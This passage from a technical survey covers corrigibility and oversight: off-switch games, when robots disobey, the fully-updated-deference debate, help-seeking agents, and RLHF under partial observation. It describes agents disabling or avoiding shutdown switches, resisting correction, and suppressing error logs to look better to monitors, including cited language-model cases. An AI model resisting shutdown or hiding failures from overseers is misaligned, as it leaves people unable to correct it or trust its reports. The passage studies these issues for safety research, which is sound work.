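Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision about the tins with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6\,(1-p)\times 10 \;-\; 0.4\,p \times 10 \;=\; 6 - 10p,$$

which exceeds 2 only while *p* is below 0.4. That limit is also the probability that the robot is wrong if it acts on its own guess. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would. If it is 99% sure about the plan, it will not wait for anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the off-switch game to a similar form, with one probability for what the person prefers and another for whether she acts rationally.

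Unequal stakes can change this considerably. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 otherwise, perhaps because one of the tins might hold her savings. Acting at once is worth 8.99. Waiting for a person who errs with probability *p* is worth 9.99 − 10.99*p*, so the robot waits if *p* is below about 9%. With stakes of +10 and −10, the limit would be 0.1%. The possibility of a rare disaster can therefore lead a robot to defer to fairly unreliable people, but only if the robot includes that disaster in its calculation.

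Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational person, whose mistakes depend on the stakes. She allows the plan with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta U)}.$$

With β = 0.5, she makes the wrong decision about a plan worth +10 or −10 less than 1% of the time, but about one worth +1 or −1 she is wrong 38% of the time. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

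$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] \;-\; |\mu|\, P(C).$$

Here π′ measures how sharply her willingness to allow the plan rises with its value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because she is more likely to allow the plan when *U* is higher, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

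Their example of when a machine should not wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

A designer might try to keep a robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Simulations in *The Off-Switch Game* show that this gives the robot a stronger incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially if it has many plans to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot must have some uncertainty to leave its switch working for a person of limited rationality.

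The off-switch game has only one round, and it assumes that overseeing the robot takes the person no effort and that she sees the whole situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when she sees only part of it, the robot may gain by disabling the switch, even if she never makes a mistake.

Over many rounds, the robot may have reason to ignore the off switch. Suppose it could do a useful job worth 1 on each of the next 30 mornings, and today a person presses the switch because the milk is boiling over. If the robot concludes only that today's plan was bad, it will get more reward by taking the milk off the stove and staying on than by shutting down. The person needs separate signals for "stop doing that" and "switch off", and the robot must have reason to think that she uses the second only when leaving it on would do more harm than good.

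### When disobedience pays

An off switch lets a person veto a plan. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a person who gives orders. In each round she tells the robot what to do, and the robot either obeys or does something else. She knows θ but is only noisily rational, so some of her orders are mistakes. Each action has a list of features φ, such as how hot or sweet a drink is, and θ gives a weight to each feature:

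$$R(a) = \theta^\top \phi(a).$$

They compare the robot with a blindly obedient one that always follows the order *o*. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward that the robot earns on average by choosing its own action:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(o)\big].$$

This is zero for a robot that always obeys, so a robot can improve on blind obedience only by sometimes disobeying.

The coffee drinker with a β of 2 orders tea by mistake on 12% of mornings, so an obedient robot earns an average of 0.88 per morning. A robot that has learned her taste brings coffee whatever she orders and earns 1. With a lower β, the robot can gain more by disobeying but takes longer to learn her taste. Milli and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations. They also prove that the optimal robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the person is perfectly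 rational. As the optimal robot learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person.

All of this assumes that the robot has the right model. If β is wrong, a cruder robot is safer, because the error does not change its actions but may change the optimal robot's. The cruder robot picks the θ under which her orders are most probable, the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, without using a starting belief. If any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would follow her first order, this one will too.

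A missing feature does more damage. Suppose a robot describes drinks only by size and strength, and can make a small weak coffee, a medium one, or a large strong one, with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights makes the medium coffee score higher than both others. Even if the user orders it every morning, the robot will treat every order as a mistake. If the robot also recorded whether the drink fits the user's favourite cup, it could find weights that explain the order, and obey it.

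In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient, and still did better than a blindly obedient one. Designers who are unsure which features to include should therefore give the robot too many rather than too few. More data does not make up for missing features. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell calls the misalignment persistent because the robot keeps choosing worse actions some of the time, indefinitely.

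The robot can test whether its model is missing features. In the version that Milli and colleagues simulated, it obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each order taken alone, whether it would have chosen to obey. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always have chosen to. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it obeys every order from then on. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when they were not. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are poor.

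### When the error is in the robot's own code

The test assumes that the rest of the robot works. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks how useful an off switch is when other parts of the robot don't work.

In his scenarios θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. One robot in ten has a programmer's sign error and values the risky path at 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky path whatever she tells it. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% earn at most 2 each and raise it by at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever orders she gives.

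Adding an off switch to the risky path does not help if the robot treats the shutdown command as evidence about θ. By its faulty reward function, stopping is the wrong choice for either θ, so it can only interpret her command as a mistake. Carey then tries several repairs:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the shutdown command as evidence | Ignores it | Below 0 |
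| Always obeys the command | Stops | 0.9 |
| Always obeys, but can take a route that avoids the switch | Takes that route | Below 0 |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Stops, but so does a working robot | 0 |
| As above, but shutting down pays what carrying on would have paid, and avoiding the switch costs a little | Stops | Above 0 |
| The same payment, but avoiding the switch brings a small gain | Avoids the switch | Below 0 |

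The 0.9 comes from ordering the safe path and then a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe path and earns 1, while a faulty one starts down the risky path and stops. The last two designs use *utility indifference*, which compensates a robot for whatever it loses by shutting down. This method fails if the robot can make even slightly better use of the switch's parts or of the time needed to reach the switch.

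The earlier theorems assume that the robot's belief about θ is correct, so they do not cover these cases. Carey also shows how a faulty robot could pass the ten-order test. If its code treats "shut down" and "carry on" as the same action, it will predict her orders perfectly during the trial period, then carry on whenever she tells it to shut down.

Carey invented the numbers in his scenarios, and they affect the result. If the sign error affected one robot in a hundred, the original game would be worth about 1.2 on average to someone who gave sensible orders. But that average would not help the person whose robot was faulty, and an off switch is meant for cases like hers. Carey argues that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system even if the rest is full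 of errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, a condition most of his repairs fail to meet. He still thinks such systems are feasible within CIRL.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two broader reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not be certain to learn our actual preferences from our decisions, or it might not value learning. The theorem about free information applies to machines that maximise expected value, and a designer cannot assume that every machine will do so.

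### Does deference end when learning ends?

Even a robot without bugs defers less as learning makes it more certain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable machine would foresee this and resist shutdown from the start. The argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which also supported Carey's research.

In Arbital's example, a machine thinks that one of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, is the right one. It has begun to pursue $U_1$ when it sees its programmers reach for the switch. It infers that $U_1$ is wrong and gives the other two equal odds. One option is a compromise *m* between them. Another is to shut down and let people pursue what they want, which will lead to $h_2$ if $U_2$ is right and to $h_3$ if $U_3$ is right. Shutting down is better if

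$$\tfrac12 U_2(m) + \tfrac12 U_3(m) \;<\; \tfrac12 U_2(h_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(h_3).$$

If the compromise achieves 50% of what is possible and people left to themselves would achieve 70%, the machine should shut down even though it is more capable than they are. So far this supports the off-switch game. But the machine could also avoid the shutdown, learn from people's behaviour whether $U_2$ or $U_3$ is right, and pursue that one. If this achieves close to 100%, it is better than both compromising and shutting down.

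Making the machine believe that it can't learn any more does not solve the problem. It had reason to shut down only because it believed that people's behaviour follows the right utility function, and if that is true, it can learn from their behaviour. Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, because the machine would average over the remaining possibilities and treat the average as a fixed goal, like the robot in the office-supplies game that makes 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves noted that if the switch is not the only source of information, a robot may gain by disabling it, learning from the other sources and then deciding.

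Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, includes a short exchange in which Russell replies to Yudkowsky that staying on to observe is itself a plan, so the off-switch game applies to it. Unless the machine is certain how the person would respond, it does best to propose the plan and wait. The person may have good reason to object, for instance if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line.

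Russell is right within the game, because the inequality holds for any plan, including one to avoid shutdown and learn more. If a person who makes no mistakes would stop that plan, the plan must be bad for her. The machine can gain by resisting only if its model of her includes some chance that she is wrong to stop it.

That is a weak safeguard against a confident machine, because people make mistakes. Suppose a robot is 99.9% sure that a plan is worth +10 rather than −10, and the person errs 5% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9.98 on average, and waiting for her decision is worth 9.49. Even if she presses the switch, the robot will be 98% sure that she is wrong. In a thousand cases like this, she would stop about 50 good plans by mistake and probably catch the one bad plan. Someone who trusts the robot's 99.9% estimate should want it to ignore her, just as the car should ignore the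 toddler.

Russell and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about whether people should trust a machine to learn a goal close enough to human values. Russell objected that MIRI's argument describes a machine that is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He added that a machine whose goal was slightly wrong, but which still achieved 99.9% of the possible value, would probably do far better for people than they could alone. Yudkowsky answered that the machine doesn't need to be certain. It will stop investigating once more evidence is not worth gathering, and he expects any learning rule that people now know how to write to leave it with a goal far from human values. If someone did find the right rule, the machine would be safe because it needed no correction. It would still refuse correction, so its designers could not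 fix a mistake such as a missing line of code.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is over whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct. Russell rejects the assumption that the machine would have ruled out the truth from the start. Yudkowsky rejects the assumption that learning would bring its model close enough to the truth, and Carey rejects the assumption that its designers will have made no serious errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's result favours the critics, because even a machine that had seen everything people do could be wrong about what they want. Russell's point about near misses is sound if the 0.1% is measured in lost value, but the results of Hong and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate leave open how often a small error in the model would cause only a small loss.

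### Obedience as a separate requirement

Designers who don't trust the machine's uncertainty can require it to obey the switch whatever it believes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result presupposes a machine that already tries to maximise a person's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate objective that ranks above the task. Benavoli and colleagues keep the assistance game but model the switch as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on what the robot is doing. Their robot can also block or cause a shutdown, and they want it to do neither.

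These designs give up the benefits of disobedience only for the switch. A robot could always stop on command and still bring coffee when someone orders tea by mistake. The remaining drawback is that people will sometimes stop good plans, which leads to an average loss of 0.49 per plan in the example with the 99.9% sure robot. Suppose that the robot's model is occasionally so wrong that a plan it is sure about would lead to a loss of 1,000, and that the person would catch such a plan 95% of the time. Guaranteed obedience would then be worthwhile if this happened more than about once in 1,900 plans.

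## Asking for help when monitoring is costly

The off-switch game does not account for the attention a person needs to oversee the robot. Someone who has to approve every cup of coffee a robot makes might as well make it herself, so a useful robot must decide when her answer is worth her time.

Suppose that each morning the right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0, and that a question costs 1 because it interrupts her. A robot that asks always serves the right drink and earns 9. A robot that serves its best guess, with confidence *p*, earns 10*p* on average. It should therefore ask as long as

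$$10p < 10 - 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 0.9.$$

Suppose the robot assumes that she wants coffee on some fixed share of mornings, and at first treats every share as equally likely. After *n* questions, all answered "coffee", its confidence that she will want coffee the next day is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 after the eighth answer, so the robot asks on the first eight mornings and then stops. A robot that planned ahead would ask for somewhat longer, since each answer also helps on later mornings. If the wrong drink caused an allergic reaction worth −1,000, the robot would need to be 99.9% confident and would ask 1,008 times.

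Stopping makes sense only if the robot's model is right. If those eight mornings fell in winter and she drinks tea in summer, the robot will bring coffee every hot morning, losing 10 each time to avoid losing 1 by asking. Its model doesn't account for seasons, and because it no longer asks, it may never find out that her preference changes with them.

### Play or ask, trust or oversee

In this example the person always answers. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), she can also choose when to pay attention. The agent has already been trained and will not be retrained. At each step it proposes an action, and a control layer around it chooses to *play*, which carries out the action, or to *ask*. At the same time, the person chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*.

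| Machine | Person | What happens | Reward if the proposed action is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | Trust | The action goes ahead | −50 |
| Play | Oversee | The action goes ahead | −50.1 |
| Ask | Trust | The action goes ahead | −50.1 |
| Ask | Oversee | She can replace the action or switch the machine off | −0.2 |

The rewards come from their first experiment, which sets a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The table assumes that the person replaces the unsafe action with a safe one. She can intervene only if the machine asks, and cannot stop it if it plays instead of asking. Overman and Bayati rule this out to model settings where forcing an intervention is too expensive or impossible, and to isolate the machine's incentive to ask.

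Their main theorem gives a condition under which more autonomy for the machine cannot harm her. It requires the game to be a *Markov potential game*, which means that a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each value then splits into Φ and a remainder that the player's own policy cannot affect:

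$$V^{AI} = \Phi(\pi^{AI}, \pi^H) + U^{AI}(\pi^H), \qquad V^{H} = \Phi(\pi^{AI}, \pi^H) + U^{H}(\pi^{AI}).$$

Suppose the machine switches from asking to playing in one situation and its value does not fall. The machine's remainder depends only on the person's policy, which has not changed, so Φ has not fallen either. The change in the person's value is the change in Φ plus any change in her own remainder. The second condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that her remainder does not fall when the machine asks less. If both conditions hold, her value does not fall.

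The ask-burden assumption fails for someone who benefits from being asked. If a trainee nurse learns from each case that a diagnostic system refers to her, the system may gain a little by deciding alone while she loses a lot. The first condition is more demanding. Giving both players the same reward is the easiest way to meet it, but this makes the theorem trivial, as Overman and Bayati more or less say, because whatever raises one player's value raises the other's. Supplying a reward that is really the human's own is harder. They don't try to learn it. Instead, the designer lists the unsafe actions in every state and sets the costs of asking and overseeing.

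They also prove weaker versions for rewards that are not quite shared. Suppose each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step. If the machine benefits from switching to playing, the switch can reduce the person's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.99 and a κ of only 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 40, four times the reward for finishing the task in their first experiment.

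Even with identical rewards, the theorem's guarantee only compares playing with asking while the person's policy stays fixed. It doesn't cover what the person and the machine could achieve if both changed. In the table, if the person trusts, the machine does better to play, since asking lowers the reward by 0.1 and changes nothing else. If the machine plays, the person does better to trust. A machine that always plays and a person who always trusts are therefore in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing alone, even though they avoid none of the hazards.

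With these numbers the bad equilibrium is easy to escape. Asking is worthwhile once she oversees more than one in 500 unsafe steps, because 0.2% of 50 offsets the penalty for asking. In the experiment, the agent had learned an efficient route across a grid of 120 squares, and the researchers then put lava on the route in three places. The simulated overseer didn't know where the goal was and could only pick a random action that avoided the lava. Both players began by intervening about half the time. After 2,500 rounds of training, violations had fallen from about 15% to zero, and each player was intervening 28.2% of the time.

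A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant with access to tools gets an incomplete instruction. For example, it is asked to place a first trade but not told the amount or whether to buy or sell. One copy of a language model with 30 billion parameters learned the machine's role, and another learned the overseer's. On scenarios they had not trained on, the machine asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the overseer oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

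So two learners can find a sensible division of labour without talking to each other. But a language model played the person, and it was as trainable as the machine. The researchers had also marked the risky steps in advance and attached penalties to them, and both players learned where to intervene by incurring those penalties. That is acceptable in a simulation, but a surgical robot that learned when to ask for help this way could injure patients.

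### What a question tells the person

Both players in the Oversight Game see everything, so when the machine asks a question, the person gets a chance to act but learns nothing new. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), only the person knows her reward function, as in CIRL, and only the machine knows how good its proposed action is. Each round starts from a fresh situation, and only the players' beliefs carry over, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

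In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the load will probably topple. The operator on the floor can't see this. To her the grasp is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is not. Her estimate is

$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49,$$

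so she would let the grasp go ahead. A question costs 100 and overseeing is free. If she treats the question as routine, she will still go by her estimate of 49 and trust. The robot foresees this and saves the 100 by not asking, and the load comes down, even though both want the same thing.

Now suppose they have agreed that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. When it asks, she knows that the shelf is broken and stops the grasp. The robot isn't sure that she minds accidents this much, but asking is worthwhile whenever the probability that she does exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. This rule doesn't depend on her prior estimate of the danger. Without the agreement, she would oversee only if she already put the chance of a hazard above 430/1270, or about 34%. Tong calls the region between the two rules a "slab" of avoidable harm. In the example, where the robot thinks she is as likely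 to mind as not, the agreement is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per round on average.

Asking for help reverses the usual roles, because the machine knows something the person doesn't and teaches her by asking. This works only if the machine asks selectively. If a robot asked before every grasp, she would learn nothing about any particular grasp from being asked. Frequent questions therefore waste her time and make the important ones easier to ignore.

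Repeated interaction can fix the failure in two ways. She may learn from accidents that this robot's fast grasps are dangerous, or the robot may ask a question she will ignore now so that she pays attention later. In the second case, Tong assumes that she takes a question into account only from the next round, and proves that asking is better than never asking if the probability the robot assigns to her minding exceeds 12% divided by the discount factor.

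Tong leaves open how the two routes compare. On these numbers, waiting is better in the warehouse. Whatever she observes after the first hazardous grasp, her probability of a hazard rises to at least 46%, already above 34%. An ignored question would lose another 100 and would not prevent the first accident either. Only an agreement made beforehand would prevent it, much as the makers of paperclips and staples needed to settle their code before they started.

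### An adviser who knows where the traps are

Learning from accidents doesn't help if the first one permanently ruins later rewards. Computer scientists call a state that does this a *trap*. A learner that knows nothing about a new environment can't be sure of avoiding traps, because it can't tell beforehand whether an untried action will lead to lasting good or lasting harm. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming either that every mistake is recoverable or that the environment resets at intervals.

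In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2017) lets the machine hand any decision to an adviser, who acts in its place while it watches. The adviser knows the reward function and how the world works, but the machine knows neither, which makes this a special case of CIRL. Delegating gives the machine evidence about the reward and gets it past dangerous choices it cannot safely test.

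In a kitchen version of Kosoy's toy example, an agent faces three unlabelled buttons. One makes a cup of coffee, for a reward of 1, one does nothing, and one permanently breaks the coffee maker. The agent can delegate the choice to an adviser, who almost never presses the third button but presses the coffee button only slightly more often than the one that does nothing. If the agent always delegated, it would get coffee about half the time. Instead, it delegates for a while, notes which button the adviser presses most, and presses that one from then on, which earns it much more than the adviser would get.

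The machine is guaranteed to earn almost all of the achievable reward as its planning horizon *t* grows, provided that its list of hypotheses includes the true one. The number of delegations grows at most in proportion to $t^{2/3}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 delegations over a horizon of a million rounds, or 1% of the rounds.

The exponent comes from a compromise between two losses. Let β measure the adviser's reliability, as before. Suppose the machine acts alone whenever it expects to lose less than $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/x}$, for some *x* that the designer chooses. Over roughly *t* rounds, acting alone costs up to $\beta^{-1}t^{1-1/x}$. A lower threshold means more delegations, up to $t^{2/x}$ of them, and each costs about $\beta^{-1}$ because the adviser is imperfect too. The two losses balance when

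$$1 - \frac1x = \frac2x, \quad\text{so}\quad x = 3.$$

The total is then about $\beta^{-1}t^{2/3}$, which goes to zero only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. The adviser must therefore become more careful as the horizon lengthens and a trap does more harm.

Kosoy also considers an adviser who has only beliefs about the world, and shows that the machine then does as well as anyone could with those beliefs. Another extension allows for *corruption*, in which someone manipulates or replaces the adviser, or tampers with the channel between adviser and machine. The machine can still learn, but only if the adviser avoids corruption as though it would lead to the worst possible behaviour. Kosoy calls the assumptions about the adviser unrealistically strong.

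*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) relaxes some of these assumptions but gives the machine the reward function from the start. The adviser must never step into a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The machine picks a hypothesis at random according to its current belief and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, it delegates to the adviser if any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action. The machine also drops hypotheses that have become improbable, so it eventually stops asking. It could drop the true hypothesis this way, though the chance of that shrinks as the horizon grows.

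### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Kosoy's methods need a list of possible worlds, and the explicit bounds from 2019 require that list to be finite. Such a list can be wrong, as it was for the robot whose list left out seasons. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) needs no list of worlds, because it has the machine ask for help whenever a situation is unlike those it has asked about before.

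In their model, the payoff of each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in it, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all *T* rounds. The machine never sees these payoffs and learns only from a mentor who, when asked, shows what she would do. Regret here is the difference between the mentor's chance of survival and the machine's.

Their discouraging first result is that, in the worst case, any machine whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, a robot might have to sort a million wild mushrooms by colour, on a scale with 10,000 narrow bands, where the right treatment for one band gives no clue to the right treatment for the next. If it asks far fewer than 10,000 questions, it has to guess in most bands, and about half its guesses are wrong. Under their assumptions, an average wrong guess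 might carry only a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe through half a million wrong guesses is about four in a million.

The positive result adds two conditions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. And what she would do in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, an assumption that they call *local generalisation*:

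$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and *x* and *x′* are two situations. The machine uses a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting, it looks for an earlier question that she answered with the predicted action, in a situation within distance ε of the current one. If there is none, it asks her. The learning algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the added risk of each mistake to *L*ε. As *T* grows, both the machine's total added risk and the share of rounds in which it asks go to zero.

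A robot that never moves avoids most accidents, so a guarantee of survival does not ensure that a machine is useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to ordinary reward. The machine's average reward approaches the mentor's in worlds with irreversible changes and infinitely many states, while its requests for help still become rare. The machine is compared with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows her own path, so early mistakes that permanently reduce the machine's reward count against it even if it acts well afterwards.

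The number of questions depends heavily on how many features it takes to describe a situation. Without constant factors, the bounds give:

| Result | Growth in questions | Questions for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy (2017) | $t^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Kosoy (2019) | $(1/(1-\gamma))^{1/4}$ | 32 |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024), one feature | $T^{5/6}$ | 100,000 |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025), one feature | $T^{3/4}$ | 32,000 |
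| Plaut and colleagues (2025), ten features | $T^{21/22}$ | 530,000 |

For Kosoy's two results, the million is the planning horizon. The 32 is misleadingly small because it leaves out a factor of the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, which is a thousand for a hundred hypotheses. The last row is a more serious problem because even with ten features, which is few for a kitchen, let alone a hospital, the mentor answers every other question and so still does much of the job. These are upper bounds, so a machine may need less help in practice, but the theorems don't guarantee that.

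The mentor needs to know less than Kosoy's 2017 adviser. She needs a consistent policy, which may be far from optimal, but the machine is then guaranteed to do only about as well as she does. If her policy is dangerous, matching it doesn't make the machine safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that where nobody can act safely almost all the time, it may be better not to use the machine at all.

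The machine must recognise unfamiliar situations. To do this, it needs a measure of distance for which local generalisation holds, but not a full description of each situation. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a measure that treated the spots as nearly identical would be wrong, and the machine would not ask for help. Similarly, on the first hot morning, the coffee robot asks again if its measure of distance includes the temperature outside, but brings coffee without asking if it compares only the time of day.

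### Learning from recorded feedback

All of these methods need someone to be available when the machine asks. *Learning Preferences without Interaction for Cooperative AI* (NeurIPS 2025) assumes that nobody is available, so the machine must learn people's preferences from a small amount of recorded feedback before it works with them.

The test environment is based on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks fill soup orders together. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows why a partner's preferences matter in this game. A person who dislikes onions may use only tomatoes, even where onion soup would score better. An agent trained with a range of high-scoring partners ignored this preference and added onions to the person's tomatoes, which produced soups worth nothing.

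Recorded feedback doesn't cover every situation the agent reaches as it practises in simulation, and training on the recordings alone can damage its ability to work with varied partners. The 2025 method therefore alternates between learning preferences from the recordings and practising to recover that ability. The paper reports strong performance across several styles of preference.

The person no longer has to keep spending time, but the machine can no longer choose its questions. With two recorded requests for coffee, the robot from the start of this section would be 75% confident and would expect a reward of 7.5 a morning from guessing, compared with 9 from asking. Eight recordings would remove that disadvantage, at least in winter. On the first hot morning, a robot that is good at recognizing unfamiliar situations could notice that its recordings don't apply, but it would have nobody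 to ask.

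## A monitor who sees only part of what happens

A person monitoring a machine can misjudge it even with unlimited time, because she usually sees a video, a log or a summary instead of everything it did. When the machine learns its reward function from her judgements, as in RLHF, her mistakes about what happened mislead it about what she wants. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what a machine learns in that situation.

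### Hidden failures and needless proof

In their model, the machine's behaviour produces a sequence of states *s*, of which the person sees only some observations *o*(*s*). She forms a belief *B* about what really happened and compares behaviours by the total reward *G* that she expects under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always produce the same observations, it therefore learns to value each sequence (up to a constant) at

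$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\; G(s').$$

This is how good the sequence looks to her, and training favours whatever looks best.

In one example, an agent installs software and a person reads the log. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1. The agent can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics chip. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves nothing in the log. The person dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −6. When the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, she can't tell whether the agent stopped or tried, failed and hid it. Her *suspicion* is the probability she gives to a hidden failure.

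| After installing the drivers, the agent | Real average (50% chance of success) | How it looks (suspicion 50%) | Real average (10% chance of success) | How it looks (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to try CUDA with normal logging, but RLHF selects the one that suppresses errors. A visible failure gives a total reward of −4, counting the drivers. A hidden one gives −5 but looks like −2, because the monitor thinks the agent may simply have stopped. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent's behaviour looks better to her than the best policy would, and she overestimates its reward by more on average.

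If the installation has a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop. But a very suspicious person takes the lack of output in the log as a sign of a hidden failure, so RLHF selects an agent that attempts the installation, which will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is called *overjustification*. The person underestimates this agent's reward by less than she would under the best policy, but the real reward is lower than under that policy. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting on the details of last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

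They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't really the best, and the best policy isn't among those that look best, at least one of these two effects must occur. The reason is simple bookkeeping. If *J* is a policy's real average reward, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ are her average overestimate and underestimate, then its apparent reward is

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

The selected policy has a higher apparent reward than the best policy but a lower real one. So either the monitor's overestimates have grown, which is deceptive inflation, or her underestimates have shrunk, which is overjustification.

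Adjusting her suspicion does not always help. With a 50% chance of success, RLHF selects the right policy once her suspicion exceeds 5/6. With a 10% chance, no level of suspicion works. An agent that suppresses errors either succeeds visibly or leaves the same log as one that stops, so on average it always looks better. In this case, the agent hides its errors if her suspicion is below 5/6 and makes the pointless attempt without hiding them if it is above.

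The monitor's judgements would be right on average if she knew the machine's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects, because she would then know how often the machine had failed when the log showed no error. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and a monitor with that knowledge would have little need for the log.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes two later experiments that found similar behaviour in language models. Denison and colleagues (2024) showed a model changing a file without the knowledge of a simulated evaluator, which then accepted that a checklist was complete. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that models could mislead real people who lacked time or expertise about the quality of the models' answers and programs. The second result extends the problem beyond missing observations, since someone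 who can read every line of a program may still not know whether it works.

### What remains ambiguous when the machine knows her beliefs

An obvious fix is to tell the learning system what the person can see and what she infers from it. The system could then interpret her approval of a silent log as approval of what she thought had happened.

This repair can still leave the reward ambiguous. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose she considers the two cases equally likely. Each is worth 10 to her, but her judgements reveal only the average. Values of 11 for a success with errors suppressed and 9 for one with normal logging would fit her judgements equally well. With a 50% chance of success, an agent that learned those values would suppress errors, even though it had a perfect model of her beliefs.

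In general, a total reward function $\tilde G$ fits all her judgements exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \text{where}\quad \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G'(s) = 0 \;\text{ for every } o.$$

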